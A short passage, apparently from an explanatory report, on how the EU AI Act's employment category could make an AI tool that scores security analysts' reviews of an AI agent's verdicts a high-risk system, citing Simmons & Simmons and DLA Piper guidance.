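A SOC could also come under the high-risk rules because of how it evaluates its analysts. The Act's employment category includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU AIA draft guidelines on high-risk*. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* says such a system may be high-risk even if a manager formally makes the final decision. An AI tool that scores how well each analyst reviews an agent's verdicts could therefore be high-risk,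 even if the agent is not.
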